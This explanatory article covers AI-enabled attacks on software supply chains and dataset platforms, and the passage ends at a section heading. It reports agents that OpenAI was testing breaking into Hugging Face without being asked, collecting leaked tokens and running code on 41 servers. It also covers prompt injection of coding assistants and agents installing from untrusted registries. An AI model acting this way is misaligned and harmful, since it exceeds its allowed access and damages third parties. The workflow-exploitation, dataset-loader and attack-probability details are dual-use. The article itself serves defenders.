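# AI-enabled attacks on software supply chains and dataset platforms

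## What are software supply chains and dataset platforms, and why do attackers want them?

A software supply chain is everything that goes into a program or handles it before it reaches users: other people's code, the systems that build the program, the stores that distribute it, and the accounts of the people who run those systems and stores. Almost all programs use packages, which are pieces of code that somebody else maintains. A developer might download one to compress a file or format a date, and that package usually pulls in several more. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the victims already trust and install, such as a package or an update, and the victims receive the tampered version through the usual distribution channels.

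Dataset platforms do a similar job for AI by letting people publish models and datasets for others to download. The best known is Hugging Face. Attackers targeted both kinds of infrastructure long before AI could carry out attacks. Now AI agents can carry them out too. An agent is a language model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps towards a goal. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Such intruders exploit a kind of trust that is much older than AI agents, and the easiest way to see it is to follow one small program from its author to a user.

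### From the author's laptop to the user's machine

Suppose a developer, Mira, wants to share a small JavaScript library she wrote to format dates. At each step in distributing it, someone trusts what someone else says, usually on the basis of an access token, a secret string that lets a program act as a user or service without a password.

The code starts on Mira's laptop, where she already depends on strangers who wrote her editor, her testing tools and the packages she works with. To share the code, she sends it to a code host, a site that stores projects along with the history of every change. The largest is GitHub, which no longer accepts a plain password for this. According to GitHub, Mira's tools must instead present either a personal access token or an SSH key, a cryptographic key whose secret half stays on her machine. In 2023, GitHub also began requiring people who contribute code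 to set up two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the password. This protects her browser login but does little once a thief has copied a working token from her disk, because the token takes the place of the login.

Mira's users trust her, anyone else she allows to change the project on the code host, and the host's own servers. Each of these has failed in other projects. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an industry framework for protecting software builds, gives real examples of attacks on links in the chain. In one, an intruder broke into the server that held the PHP programming language's source code and inserted two malicious changes. In another, a contractor used legitimate access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, to redirect funds to themself.

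When Mira saves a new version, she starts a build workflow, a series of automated steps that test, build and publish the project. GitHub's service for this, GitHub Actions, runs the steps on virtual machines. Mira has to trust every tool the workflow downloads and runs. GitHub creates a new token at the start of each job. It works only inside that project and expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines, which limits what a thief can do with it. A second token, which many projects keep in their workflow settings to publish the finished package, is more useful to attackers. According to npm's *About access tokens*, a workflow with such a token can complete tasks "as you", meaning as the person who created it. Attackers can also target the build platform itself, as in the SolarWinds case on SLSA's list, where they planted an implant that added malicious behaviour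 during each build.

The workflow sends the result to a package registry, a public or private store from which other people's computers download software components automatically. JavaScript developers mostly use npm, which GitHub owns, and Python developers use PyPI. The registry cannot tell whether a new version was really Mira's idea. It checks credentials, and npm has been tightening them:

- If Mira publishes from her laptop, she logs in and gets a session that lapses after two hours, and npm asks for a second factor when she publishes. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced this in December 2025, on the day npm permanently revoked its old "classic" tokens.
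- If she stores a token in her workflow, it can publish for at most 90 days before she must replace it. She can set it to skip the second factor, since no human is present to supply one.
- She can do without a stored token altogether. With the arrangement that npm's *Trusted publishers* explains, she names one workflow in one project, and npm accepts new versions from that workflow on the strength of a credential that exists only for a short time. She can add a rule that a maintainer, a person responsible for the project, must approve each version before it goes live.

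The stored token is less secure, because a thief who finds one that skips the second factor can publish a new version of Mira's library in her name without her laptop or password. npm plans to stop stored tokens from publishing new versions directly, starting in January 2027. SLSA's example of an attack at this stage is Codecov, where an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which users downloaded directly.

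The last stop is the computer of a user, Omar, who installs the library with one command. He needs no token, because public packages are open to everybody. He chooses packages by name and sometimes picks the wrong one. An attacker once exploited this kind of mistake by uploading a malicious package with a name close to that of Browserify, a popular JavaScript tool. For years, packages could also run code as soon as he installed them. In *Implement `ignore-scripts` to harden npm usage*, a WordPress developer, johnbillion, complained that a single install ran the setup scripts of every package in the tree, including dependencies. GitHub changed that default in July 2026 with npm version 12, which runs these scripts only if the user explicitly allows them (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). The change helps only users who upgrade, and only during installation.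 When Omar later runs a program that uses Mira's library, her code still runs, usually with the same access to his files as any of his other programs.

### How a dataset platform differs from a registry

Hugging Face says its Hub hosts over three million models, one million datasets and two million small applications called Spaces. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users in 2025. The Hub is much like a code host and a registry combined. Each model or dataset sits in a repository that records its history with Git, the version-control system GitHub uses, and a program can fetch a dataset with one line of code.

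Hugging Face also uses access tokens. According to its *Hub Python Library documentation*, when a user logs in from the command line, the tool saves a token on the user's machine and renews it while the user stays active. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes tokens that can only read, tokens that can also write, and "fine-grained" tokens that reach only particular models or datasets. It warns that after a leak, anyone can read or write the owner's private repositories until the owner replaces the token. Anyone who finds another person's token can have it cancelled without proving any connection to the account, which is sensible because tokens so often end up in public code.

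Careful tampering is much harder to spot in a model or dataset than in Mira's library, which a reviewer can read in an afternoon. A model consists of millions or billions of numbers, and a dataset may have more rows than anyone will ever look at. One form of tampering is data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants.

The other difference, which matters more for break-ins, is that a dataset platform opens the files it hosts, while a registry mainly stores packages and passes them on. Mira's code runs on Omar's computer, not on npm's. Every dataset page on the Hub shows a table that visitors can search and filter. Hugging Face's *Data Studio* explains that to produce this table, the platform converts the first five gigabytes of every dataset into Parquet, a format suited to fast queries, unless the data is already in that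 format. Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer* describes a server that does this work in advance and stores the results in a database. Paying customers get the same service for their private datasets. Spaces go further by letting users run their own applications on the platform.

Anyone who can upload a file to a dataset platform can get the platform's computers to process it. If the software that reads the file has a flaw, a malicious upload may lead to remote code execution, which means the attacker can run code of their choice on someone else's computer. The flaw may be a zero-day, one that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. The usual precaution is to process such files in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program or agent from reaching anything else. If the isolation is incomplete, the attacker can try lateral movement, which means going from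 the first compromised machine to others on the same network. Those machines may hold private models, customers' data, or credentials that give access to more systems.

### Why one break-in reaches many victims

SLSA describes dependencies as "highly recursive": each package a program relies on has its own author, code host, build and registry, with the same weak points. Suppose 20 packages use Mira's date library, 20 other packages use each of those, and 20 programs use each package in that second group. Her code would then be in 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 projects, and most of their developers would never have heard of her.

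An attacker with a package maintainer's publishing token can release one bad version. Many projects accept small updates automatically, and if a tenth of them fetch the new version before anyone notices, 842 will have installed it. If one in ten of those has a developer whose machine holds a publishing token for another package, the attacker can spread from about 84 more packages, each with its own users. The Shai-Hulud attack copied itself quickly through npm, and johnbillion attributed part of its success to the setup scripts that used to run on every install.

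The same arithmetic shows Omar's risk. Suppose he installs 10 packages, each of which brings in 5 more, each of which brings in 3. He now relies on 10 + 50 + 150 = 210 packages, too many for him to check in practice. If each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hijacked in a given year, the chance of at least one hijacking would be 1 − 0.999²¹⁰, or about 19%.

Software dependencies overlap. Most packages have few users, but nearly all software depends on a small number of them. This helps attackers, who can target one obscure package that many systems need.

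### A worked example: the XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free compression library widely used on Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In 2024 it was found to contain a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, added by a contributor who had spent more than two years earning Collin's trust.

The contributor used the name Jia Tan. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and kept sending useful ones. In the spring of 2022, complaints about slow progress appeared on the project's mailing list under other names. When Collin answered that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, one of the complainers suggested that he hand the project on. The journalist Brian Krebs found that many of the email addresses used had never appeared anywhere else online, even in data breaches. LWN's *Free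 software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports a widespread belief that the complaints came from sock puppets, fake accounts made for the purpose. This is an inference, but a strong one. By the end of December 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a first release.

Tan then began receiving reports from Google's automated bug-finding service, and in January 2024 gained control of the project's web page. On 23 February 2024 Tan added the backdoor, hidden in binary files that looked like test data, which reviewers had little reason to examine. The release a day later contained an altered script, absent from the public source code, that assembled the hidden pieces when Linux distributors built the package.

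The real target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use the XZ library directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified it to work with systemd, the software that manages services on most Linux machines, and a systemd component depended on XZ. The backdoor reached OpenSSH through that chain and would have let the attacker run any command on an affected server without logging in.

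Andres Freund, a developer, found the backdoor in late March after noticing that logins on his test machines were using too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the bad library installed and 0.3 seconds without it, and wrote that he was not a security researcher. The bad versions had been out for about a month, and distributions had mostly put them only into pre-release editions, such as the Fedora 40 beta. Tan and a supporting account had been pressing distributions to adopt them. With a little more time, or a faster backdoor, the code would probably have reached ordinary servers.

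Debian immediately went back to an older version, and Collin published clean releases on 29 May 2024. His account, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), confirms that Tan created and signed both bad releases. Tan didn't need to steal a token because Collin had freely given him access, so a credential check would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the release with the public source code would have revealed the extra script, but developers routinely add such files when they package a release, so its presence alone would not have looked odd. After the discovery, Arch Linux, another distribution, switched to building XZ directly from the public source.

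## Who could use AI for such an attack, and how much would the AI do?

Whoever wrote under the name Jia Tan did all the work, from the programming to spending two years winning Collin's trust. With AI, different parties can supply different parts of an attack. An attack on a software supply chain requires a motive, skill and, usually, a working access token. The four threat models, which are descriptions of attackers that defenders plan against, differ in who supplies each of these.

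### Four threat models

The most familiar case is the assisted attacker, a person who uses AI as a helper. Somebody who wants Mira's npm token asks a chatbot for a convincing email and a program to search her disk, then sends the email himself. He chooses to attack and steals the token, and the AI adds to his skill. Defenders see ordinary phishing emails and malware, which their existing tools may still catch, but they may see many more of them.

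*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to develop malware and only 54 used it for lateral movement. The sample covers only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it may not represent attackers in general. Leaked chats also support other signs that The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, developed its tools with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification of AI threats by the British security company Sophos.

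A person can also tell an agent to find tokens that can publish popular packages and leave it to choose the targets. The agent supplies most of the skill and collects tokens from whatever it breaks into. Defenders would see someone probe many projects in a short time and change approach soon after each failure. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks" since September 2026. These programs direct AI agents through an attack, and security testers originally built them for authorised work. The framework drawing the most attention is Artex.

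The fullest documented case of an AI-run intrusion is the campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty government and infrastructure targets. According to Sophos, the agent scanned for weaknesses, broke in through a public web server, collected credentials and moved through the victim's cloud systems. This only partly fits the launched agent, because people set the objectives and the agent decided what to probe next. The bots that attacked open-source projects on GitHub in 2026 probably fit better.

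An accidental attacker is an AI agent that carries out an attack nobody intended. The main case is the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI was testing its agents and had not asked them to break into another company. The AI supplies the skill and uses access tokens that it received for its task or found along the way. To the victim, this looks much like a deliberate attack, and only the operator, who has the agent's instructions, can easily tell the difference. Even with the instructions, the reason for the agent's behavior may be unclear. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) says that one reported step, in which an agent gained extra access, could be a failure to respect the limits of the task or simply a technical route to more privileges.

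The usual risk formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. This works badly when an agent has no hostile intent but could still contribute to serious harm. If an agent scores 0 out of 10 for hostile intent, 9 for its contribution to the harm and 9 for impact, multiplying gives 0 and adding gives 18. Guru and colleagues chose to add the scores for this reason. Their example is a beginner who accidentally gets a coding agent to produce an exploit that can spread by itself. They warn that the sum measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would work.

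Finally, an attacker can hijack the victim's own AI assistant through prompt injection, which means planting text worded so that an AI system reading it will obey it as an instruction. Mira might ask her coding assistant to sort through bug reports, one of which contains an instruction to send her npm token to a stranger. The stranger plans the theft, and the assistant carries it out without Mira knowing. The assistant runs on her machine under her name, and *From Thinker to Society* (2026) points out that identity checks fail in such cases because the agent holds legitimate credentials.

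Attackers came close to this in August 2025 with malicious versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool. Their code looked for AI assistants on developers' machines and prompted them to search for files that might hold secrets. This was not pure prompt injection, since the attackers' own code was already running on those machines. An assistant can also do damage without any planted text, by installing a package that an attacker has tampered with. Sophos notes that this shortens the time between publication and execution, because no human reads the list of changes first.

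These threat models can combine. For example, a person could launch an agent that plants text for other people's assistants to read, and defenders would then have to deal with both threats.

### A scale of autonomy

The threat models describe who wanted the attack and where its parts came from. How much of the work and decision-making the AI did is a separate question.

| Level | What the AI does | What people still do | Evidence for this level |
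|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Gives advice, or writes text and code | Choose and carry out every step | Chat records containing material that investigators later find in the attack |
| Executes | Carries out a step that a person chose | Choose each next step | Tool logs with a human instruction before each step |
| Plans | Chooses its own steps towards a goal and recovers from failures | Set the goal and usually the target, and make the main decisions | Logs with long runs of varied actions between human messages |
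| Runs a whole campaign | Chooses targets, attacks them and moves on to others | Start it, at most | Agent logs that match the records of several victims, with no human direction in between |

An assisted attacker mostly uses the AI at the first two levels, while a launched agent works at the upper two. A hijacked assistant can do great harm even at a low level, because it can send a token to a stranger with a single command.

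An attacker's claims are weak evidence for any level of AI involvement. Criminals who sell tools benefit from claiming that their AI does everything, and someone facing prosecution might prefer to blame the agent. Leaked private chats are better evidence because they were not written for the public. Logs are the strongest, especially when the victim's records match the AI provider's, because the victim and the provider each see only part of the attack. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* explains that the GTG-1002 operation looked to Anthropic like thousands of small, plausible security tasks. An investigator who saw only one of those requests might have placed the case at "suggests".

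Speed alone doesn't show that an AI planned an attack, since ordinary scanners send thousands of requests a minute without any AI. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) distinguishes agents from scanners by their ability to decide which parts of an application look promising, write their own exploits and interpret the results. Logs that show this kind of adjustment are good evidence of planning. Knowing which tool an attacker used helps little. About 80% of the actors in the study by Guru and colleagues misused Claude Code, which can run commands itself, but their risk scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used only the chat interface.

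The 54 actors who used Claude for lateral movement, or moving between systems inside a victim's network, had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all actors in the study. The share of actors the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. They attribute the rise partly to more requests for help with live operations, but say better detection may also have contributed.

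GTG-1002 belongs at "plans" because of the limited human role. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the developer's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work in the intrusion, with people involved only at critical decisions. The percentage alone would not justify placing the case this high, since an AI could do 90% of the work while a person made every decision. The same report, published in February, five months before the Hugging Face intrusion, found no reported case of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real-world attack from start to finish. It attributed this to systems losing track of their progress and failing to recover from simple errors.

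*Cybersecurity AI* has its own, stricter scale, with six levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. At the top level, which the paper called "aspirational" in 2025, an AI handles all security tasks in all conditions without human help. An agent can run a whole campaign without reaching that level, because it only needs to beat the targets it attacks. The scale also doesn't measure skill. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, meaning independence from the user, from capability, meaning how well an agent performs. An unskilled agent that nobody supervises is highly autonomous, and it may still succeed if it can try often enough.

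### Why many cheap attempts matter

Suppose one attempt to steal a publishing token succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18% after ten attempts and about 87% after a hundred. A human attacker with a 2% chance would give up long before the hundredth attempt, but an AI agent that costs little to run may reasonably make a hundred attempts in an afternoon.

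Small improvements in the AI also make a large difference. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists "attackers only need one success" as an advantage for attackers and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" as one for defenders. Both can be true at once. Suppose an attack has five steps, each of which works 46% of the time. The whole attack then works about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). If each step improves to 60%, the whole attack works about 8% of the time, and an attacker needs about 9 attempts instead of 35 for an even chance of at least one success.

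Real attempts aren't independent, though. If Mira has no token on her laptop, the hundredth search of it will fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose that one project in ten has a weakness the agent can exploit, that each attempt on such a project works 20% of the time, and that attempts on the other nine never work. One attempt on a random project then succeeds 2% of the time. A hundred attempts on that same project succeed only about 10% of the time, because nine times in ten it has nothing the agent can exploit. If the agent instead makes one attempt on each of a hundred random projects, the chance of at least one success goes back to 87%. This gives an attacker a strong reason to let an agent choose its own targets, and it makes the launched agent particularly dangerous to open-source projects, which number in the millions and publish their code.

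Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. The NCSC says agentic frameworks learn instantly from their failures, so p may rise from one attempt to the next. Many projects also use the same build tools. An agent that learns to exploit a mistake in one workflow can look for the same mistake in others, and its successes will then come in clusters.

Detection changes the sum because each failure can end the campaign. Let d be the chance that defenders notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out. On each try the attacker succeeds with probability p, gets shut out with probability (1 − p)d, or carries on. If the attacker keeps trying until one of the first two happens, the chance of success is

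p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of being detected and getting the attacker banned, the attacker's overall chance of success is at most 0.02 ÷ 0.069, or about 29%, however many attempts they make. If the chance of detection is 20%, it falls to about 9%. Defenders therefore don't need to catch every attempt, as long as the ban holds. If the attacker can return under three new accounts and the four runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75% at the 5% detection rate.

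The NCSC's advice affects several terms in this sum. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists limits on how many requests an account can make, which lower n. It also lists restrictions on sign-ups with disposable email addresses, which make a ban harder to evade. The guidance also recommends honeytokens, decoy credentials that no legitimate user would touch, which raise d and waste the agent's attempts.

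For now d may be fairly high. According to Martin, the NCSC finds the frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but warns that this may change if their makers start to prioritise stealth. Defenders also have to act on alerts quickly, because an alert read the next morning adds almost nothing to d. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond*, which covers reports by Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the NCSC, describes agents that sometimes adapt within minutes and leave bursts of activity behind them.

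The number of people making such attempts is hard to estimate. Infosecurity Magazine cites the security firm Infrawatch, which tracked 10,848 services running these frameworks on 8,105 hosts. Legitimate testers use the same software, so this isn't a count of attackers.

### How published classifications compare

The NCSC mostly classifies AI's effect by whether it changes what attackers can do. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. This assessment fits the assisted attacker and the lower end of the launched agent category. The report treated prompt injection and supply-chain attacks on AI systems separately, as ways into an organisation that uses AI. The NCSC's annual review, which includes *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), expects AI to raise hostile actors'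 speed, scale and efficiency but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), no AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. An agent stealing a leaked token would not count as a new class of attack, even if a person had little to do with it. An accidental attacker is harder to classify, because there may be no hostile actor whose goals could be assessed.

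MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains two catalogues that security teams use as a common vocabulary. ATT&CK lists the techniques attackers use, such as stealing credentials, and applies whether a person or an AI carries them out. Guru and colleagues could fit all 13,873 of their observations into it, but found no entry for an AI that links the techniques together and decides what to do next. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score, but a count of techniques would not have picked it out. It used 30, while the median actor used 16 and several low-risk actors used more than 30. The other catalogue, ATLAS, concentrates on attacks against AI systems, including prompt injection, so it covers the hijacked assistant best.

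Sophos's scheme comes closest to the four threat models. It divides malicious uses of AI into "AI-generated" and "AI-augmented" attacks, which correspond roughly to the assisted attacker, and "AI-orchestrated" attacks, which correspond to the launched agent. The other half of the scheme covers attacks on AI systems. Both halves cover only malicious acts, so neither has an obvious place for the accidental attacker.

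The scheme is better at sorting malware that queries an AI model while it runs. In 2025, the malware LameHug queried a model hosted on Hugging Face for commands to run on Ukrainian government computers. Ukraine's cyber emergency team linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28. Sophos calls the attack AI-augmented. By the standards above, it is an assisted attack at the level "executes", because people designed the malware but nobody checked each command. It therefore falls under the same threat model as a phishing email written with a chatbot, although defenders would look for quite different signs.

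Academic classifications tend to focus on how someone attacks an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sorts attacks into eight classes by the mechanism that decides the outcome, with separate classes for prompt injection, coding agents, and agent skills and supply chains. *SoK* (2026) sorts them by seven attacker goals and treats supply-chain compromise as a means to other ends. Both describe what went wrong inside the agent more precisely than the label "hijacked assistant" does, but neither has an obvious place for someone who merely asks a chatbot to write malware. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* makes more room for the accidental attacker, with a class for agents that treat their goals or their sandbox as something to exploit. It also has a class for speed and scale, which can amplify all the others, whereas the four threat models have no separate category for speed.

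## What are the steps of an attack, and where does AI change them?

An attack on a software supply chain or a dataset platform has up to eight steps. The attacker finds a target, gets in, runs code there, collects access tokens, moves to other machines, alters or publishes something, spreads to new victims and takes data out. Most attacks skip some of these. Jia Tan never needed a stolen token, and a thief who already holds Mira's publishing token can go straight to releasing a bad version of her library. AI helps a lot with some steps and very little with others.

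### Finding a target

Open-source projects publish their build workflows along with their code, so anyone can look for mistakes in them. Long before AI agents existed, search programs could find every project with a particular risky setting. But an attacker then had to read each project, work out which files its workflow would run, and prepare a change that suited its programming language. This was slow, and few attackers would do it for hundreds of hobby projects like Mira's.

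An agent can do this reading for every project on the list. In *Six Accounts, One Actor*, the security company Wiz traced more than 500 malicious change requests on GitHub in March and April 2026 to a single attacker, who sent over 475 of them within 26 hours. By then the attacker was tailoring each request to the target's programming language, and Wiz took this, together with the pace, as a sign of AI. The tailoring was often poor, and one Python project received a file that only a Rust project would run. The main gain for the attacker here is reaching more projects, which even a careless agent makes possible.

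### Tokens left in public files

The simplest way in is a token that its owner published by accident. Mira might paste her token into a settings file, forget about it, and publish the project. Deleting the token later doesn't help, because it stays in the project's history.

According to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, public GitHub commits (saved changes to a project) exposed 28,649,024 new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of commits grew by 43%, so the average commit leaked slightly less than in 2024. GitGuardian also found about twice as many leaks in AI-assisted commits. That doesn't show that AI tools cause leaks, since the people who use them may be less experienced or may work on projects that need more access tokens. When it released the report, GitGuardian (2026) added that owners weren't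 dealing with leaked secrets fast enough to keep up.

Programs that search for text that looks like a token are also old. A thief still had to work out which service each token opened and what it allowed. In July 2026, an agent did this without a person. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, one of the company's agents found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and passed the tokens to other agents.

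The fix is to cancel a leaked token immediately. Leaked tokens are also less useful to whoever finds them if they expire within hours and open only one project.

### Build workflows that run a stranger's code

Suppose Omar finds a bug in Mira's library and sends her a pull request, a proposed change that she can accept or refuse. Her workflow tests it automatically, often before she has read it, so Omar's code runs on the build machine. This is fairly safe if the run gets no secrets except a token with few permissions.

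GitHub also offers a trigger, `pull_request_target`, that starts a workflow with the project's rights. Projects use it for chores such as labelling new pull requests. If the same workflow also runs files from the proposed change, a stranger's code runs where it can reach Mira's publishing token. Christopher Robinson, chief security architect at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), warned in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026) that a bot called hackerbot-claw was exploiting this mistake and similar ones. In another variant, the stranger puts commands into the name of a file or branch, and a carelessly written workflow runs them.

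Robinson advises using the weaker trigger wherever possible and never running outsiders' code in a workflow that has special rights. Workflows should start with read-only access, and a maintainer should approve a newcomer's change before any workflow runs on it. These measures worked in the spring campaign, where Wiz found that fewer than 10% of the attempts it analysed succeeded, mostly against small hobby projects. Larger projects such as Sentry and NixOS blocked the attack with approval rules and limits on who or what could start a workflow.

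People disagree about whose mistake this is. Robinson blames weak project settings. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, blames GitHub. SANS, a security training organisation, quotes him calling the design of GitHub Actions "plain irresponsible". A project can fix its own settings today, but a safer design would also protect maintainers who never read security advisories. Protecting them matters more now that agents make it practical to attack them.

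An AI agent makes less difference once the attack is under way. The spring attacker's code tried to create new workflows with tokens that usually lacked permission to do so, and Wiz concluded that the campaign showed "automation, not understanding".

### Packages that run code when installed

An attacker can also publish a malicious package and let victims download it themselves. Python's installer can run a package's own code during installation, as npm did by default until version 12. Often Omar's only chance to protect himself is to notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar registry before he presses enter.

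Attackers give malicious packages names that people easily mistake for real ones, and this worked well without AI. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a researcher who counted 45,334 installations of lookalike packages in two weeks. Attackers can also publish a package under the same name as a company's internal one, so that the company's computers download the public version by mistake. A security researcher used this method to get into systems at Apple and Microsoft. Registries block some confusing names, and companies can set their installers to fetch internal packages from only one place.

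Bagmar and Saraf built Python projects with a trap in the setup instructions and asked coding agents to set them up, with no hint about security. They used twelve traps and nine combinations of a model with a harness, the program through which the model runs commands. The agents caught obviously misspelled package names in almost every run but sometimes missed plausible variants, such as a real name without its hyphen. When the instructions pointed to an untrusted registry, almost all the agents installed from it.

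The harness mattered as much as the model. In one test, when the untrusted registry ran on the developer's own machine, the same model caught it in 10 of 10 runs with one harness and 9 of 30 with another. When the registry was on the open web, the model caught it in 0 of 10 runs with the first harness and 10 of 10 with the second. A company therefore can't judge its coding agent's safety by the model alone.

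The models seemed able to identify security checks that they failed to run. One agent installed a lookalike package that was live on PyPI, and when the researchers asked whether it had verified the package, it described in full the checks it had skipped. Security instructions in the prompt helped only with the kind of trap they mentioned. A simple program that checked names, sources and versions before any code ran closed most of that gap. Many of the traps had only ten runs per combination, so small differences between tools mean little, but the failure on untrusted registries was too consistent to be explained by small samples.

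In this case, the attacker benefits because an AI system, instead of a person, follows the project's instructions. The attacker only has to change those instructions, and maintainers often accept documentation changes with little review.

### Names that coding models invent

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. For example, a developer who asks for a program that reads weather data may get instructions to install a package with a plausible name that nobody has registered. The installation fails, but if an attacker later registers the name, the same command will install the package and run the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Attackers can find suitable names by prompting models with the kinds of questions that developers ask.

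*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how often models recommend packages that don't exist. The researchers generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code by giving 16 models questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, and tasks that another model had written from descriptions of popular packages. They took package names from the install commands and also asked each model which packages were needed, then checked the names against lists from PyPI and npm dated January 2024. Of 2.23 million package recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) were for packages that didn't exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

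An attacker has to register an invented package name before a victim's model suggests it, so random errors would be of little use. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name never came back in 39% of cases, but it came back all ten times in 43%, so a large share of these errors is predictable.

The best models have barely improved since. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of invented packages among those they mentioned ranged from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini). DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, had a rate of 4.8%, so the wide gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among the leading ones. The models now invent Python packages at a higher rate than JavaScript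 packages, which reverses the 2024 result.

The comparison with 2024 is approximate. Churilov counted names in install commands and import statements, while Spracklen's team also asked the models to list the packages. The old prompts may also be in the newer models' training data, which would make the new rates look too low. Small choices in counting also affect the rates. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. The November 2026 version checked every name against the live registries and stopped counting correct code that refers to a real package by another name, and every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

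Small models hallucinate packages far more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for eight models writing Python, some of them very small. It also reports that letting the models look up package information before answering cut the rate to 11.5%. A lookup helps much less once an attacker has registered a hallucinated name, because the package then exists.

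The five models Churilov tested all invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach customers of several AI companies. Churilov estimates that a survey of this size would cost an attacker about $1,160.

So far, attackers don't seem to have rushed to register the package names that AI models invent. Of the 2,282 invented names from the five models, people had registered 25, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, and some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names so that attackers couldn't. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public during those six months, but people registered the names on it no more often than the rest. That sample was too small to reveal anything but a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to more than 10%.

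Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the models' answers contained an invented package name. If the registered names came up as often as the others, roughly two to four answers in 10,000 would recommend a package that somebody had since registered, and only some of those packages would be malicious. An attacker who registered only the most frequently repeated names would have them recommended more often. The models also still suggest at least 23 names that hosted malware before the registries removed it.

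Registries can block package names that models often invent. Developers can install only from an approved list, or check a new package's age and history, because a package's existence is no evidence that it is safe.

### Dataset files that make the server run code

An uploaded file can exploit a dataset platform's loading software in two common ways. Some file formats let a dataset refer to data stored in another file. If the platform's server follows that reference without checking it, it may read one of its own private files and show the contents as rows of data. A dataset may also include a description that the software uses to locate the data. If the software runs part of that description as code, the attacker gets remote code execution on the server.

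OpenAI's agents used both against Hugging Face in July 2026. The first exposed production credentials, and the second let the agents run their own commands. They eventually ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets.

The standard fix is to refuse references to files outside the dataset and treat descriptions strictly as data. The sandbox that opens uploads should also have no valuable credentials and no route to the internal network, since there will always be another flaw in some file format.

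This kind of attack used to require an expert who knew obscure features of data formats and could guess how somebody else's server would handle them. An agent has broad knowledge of public software and can keep trying one format after another. The agents read a server file and ran a command for the first time on the same day.

### Collecting tokens and moving to other machines

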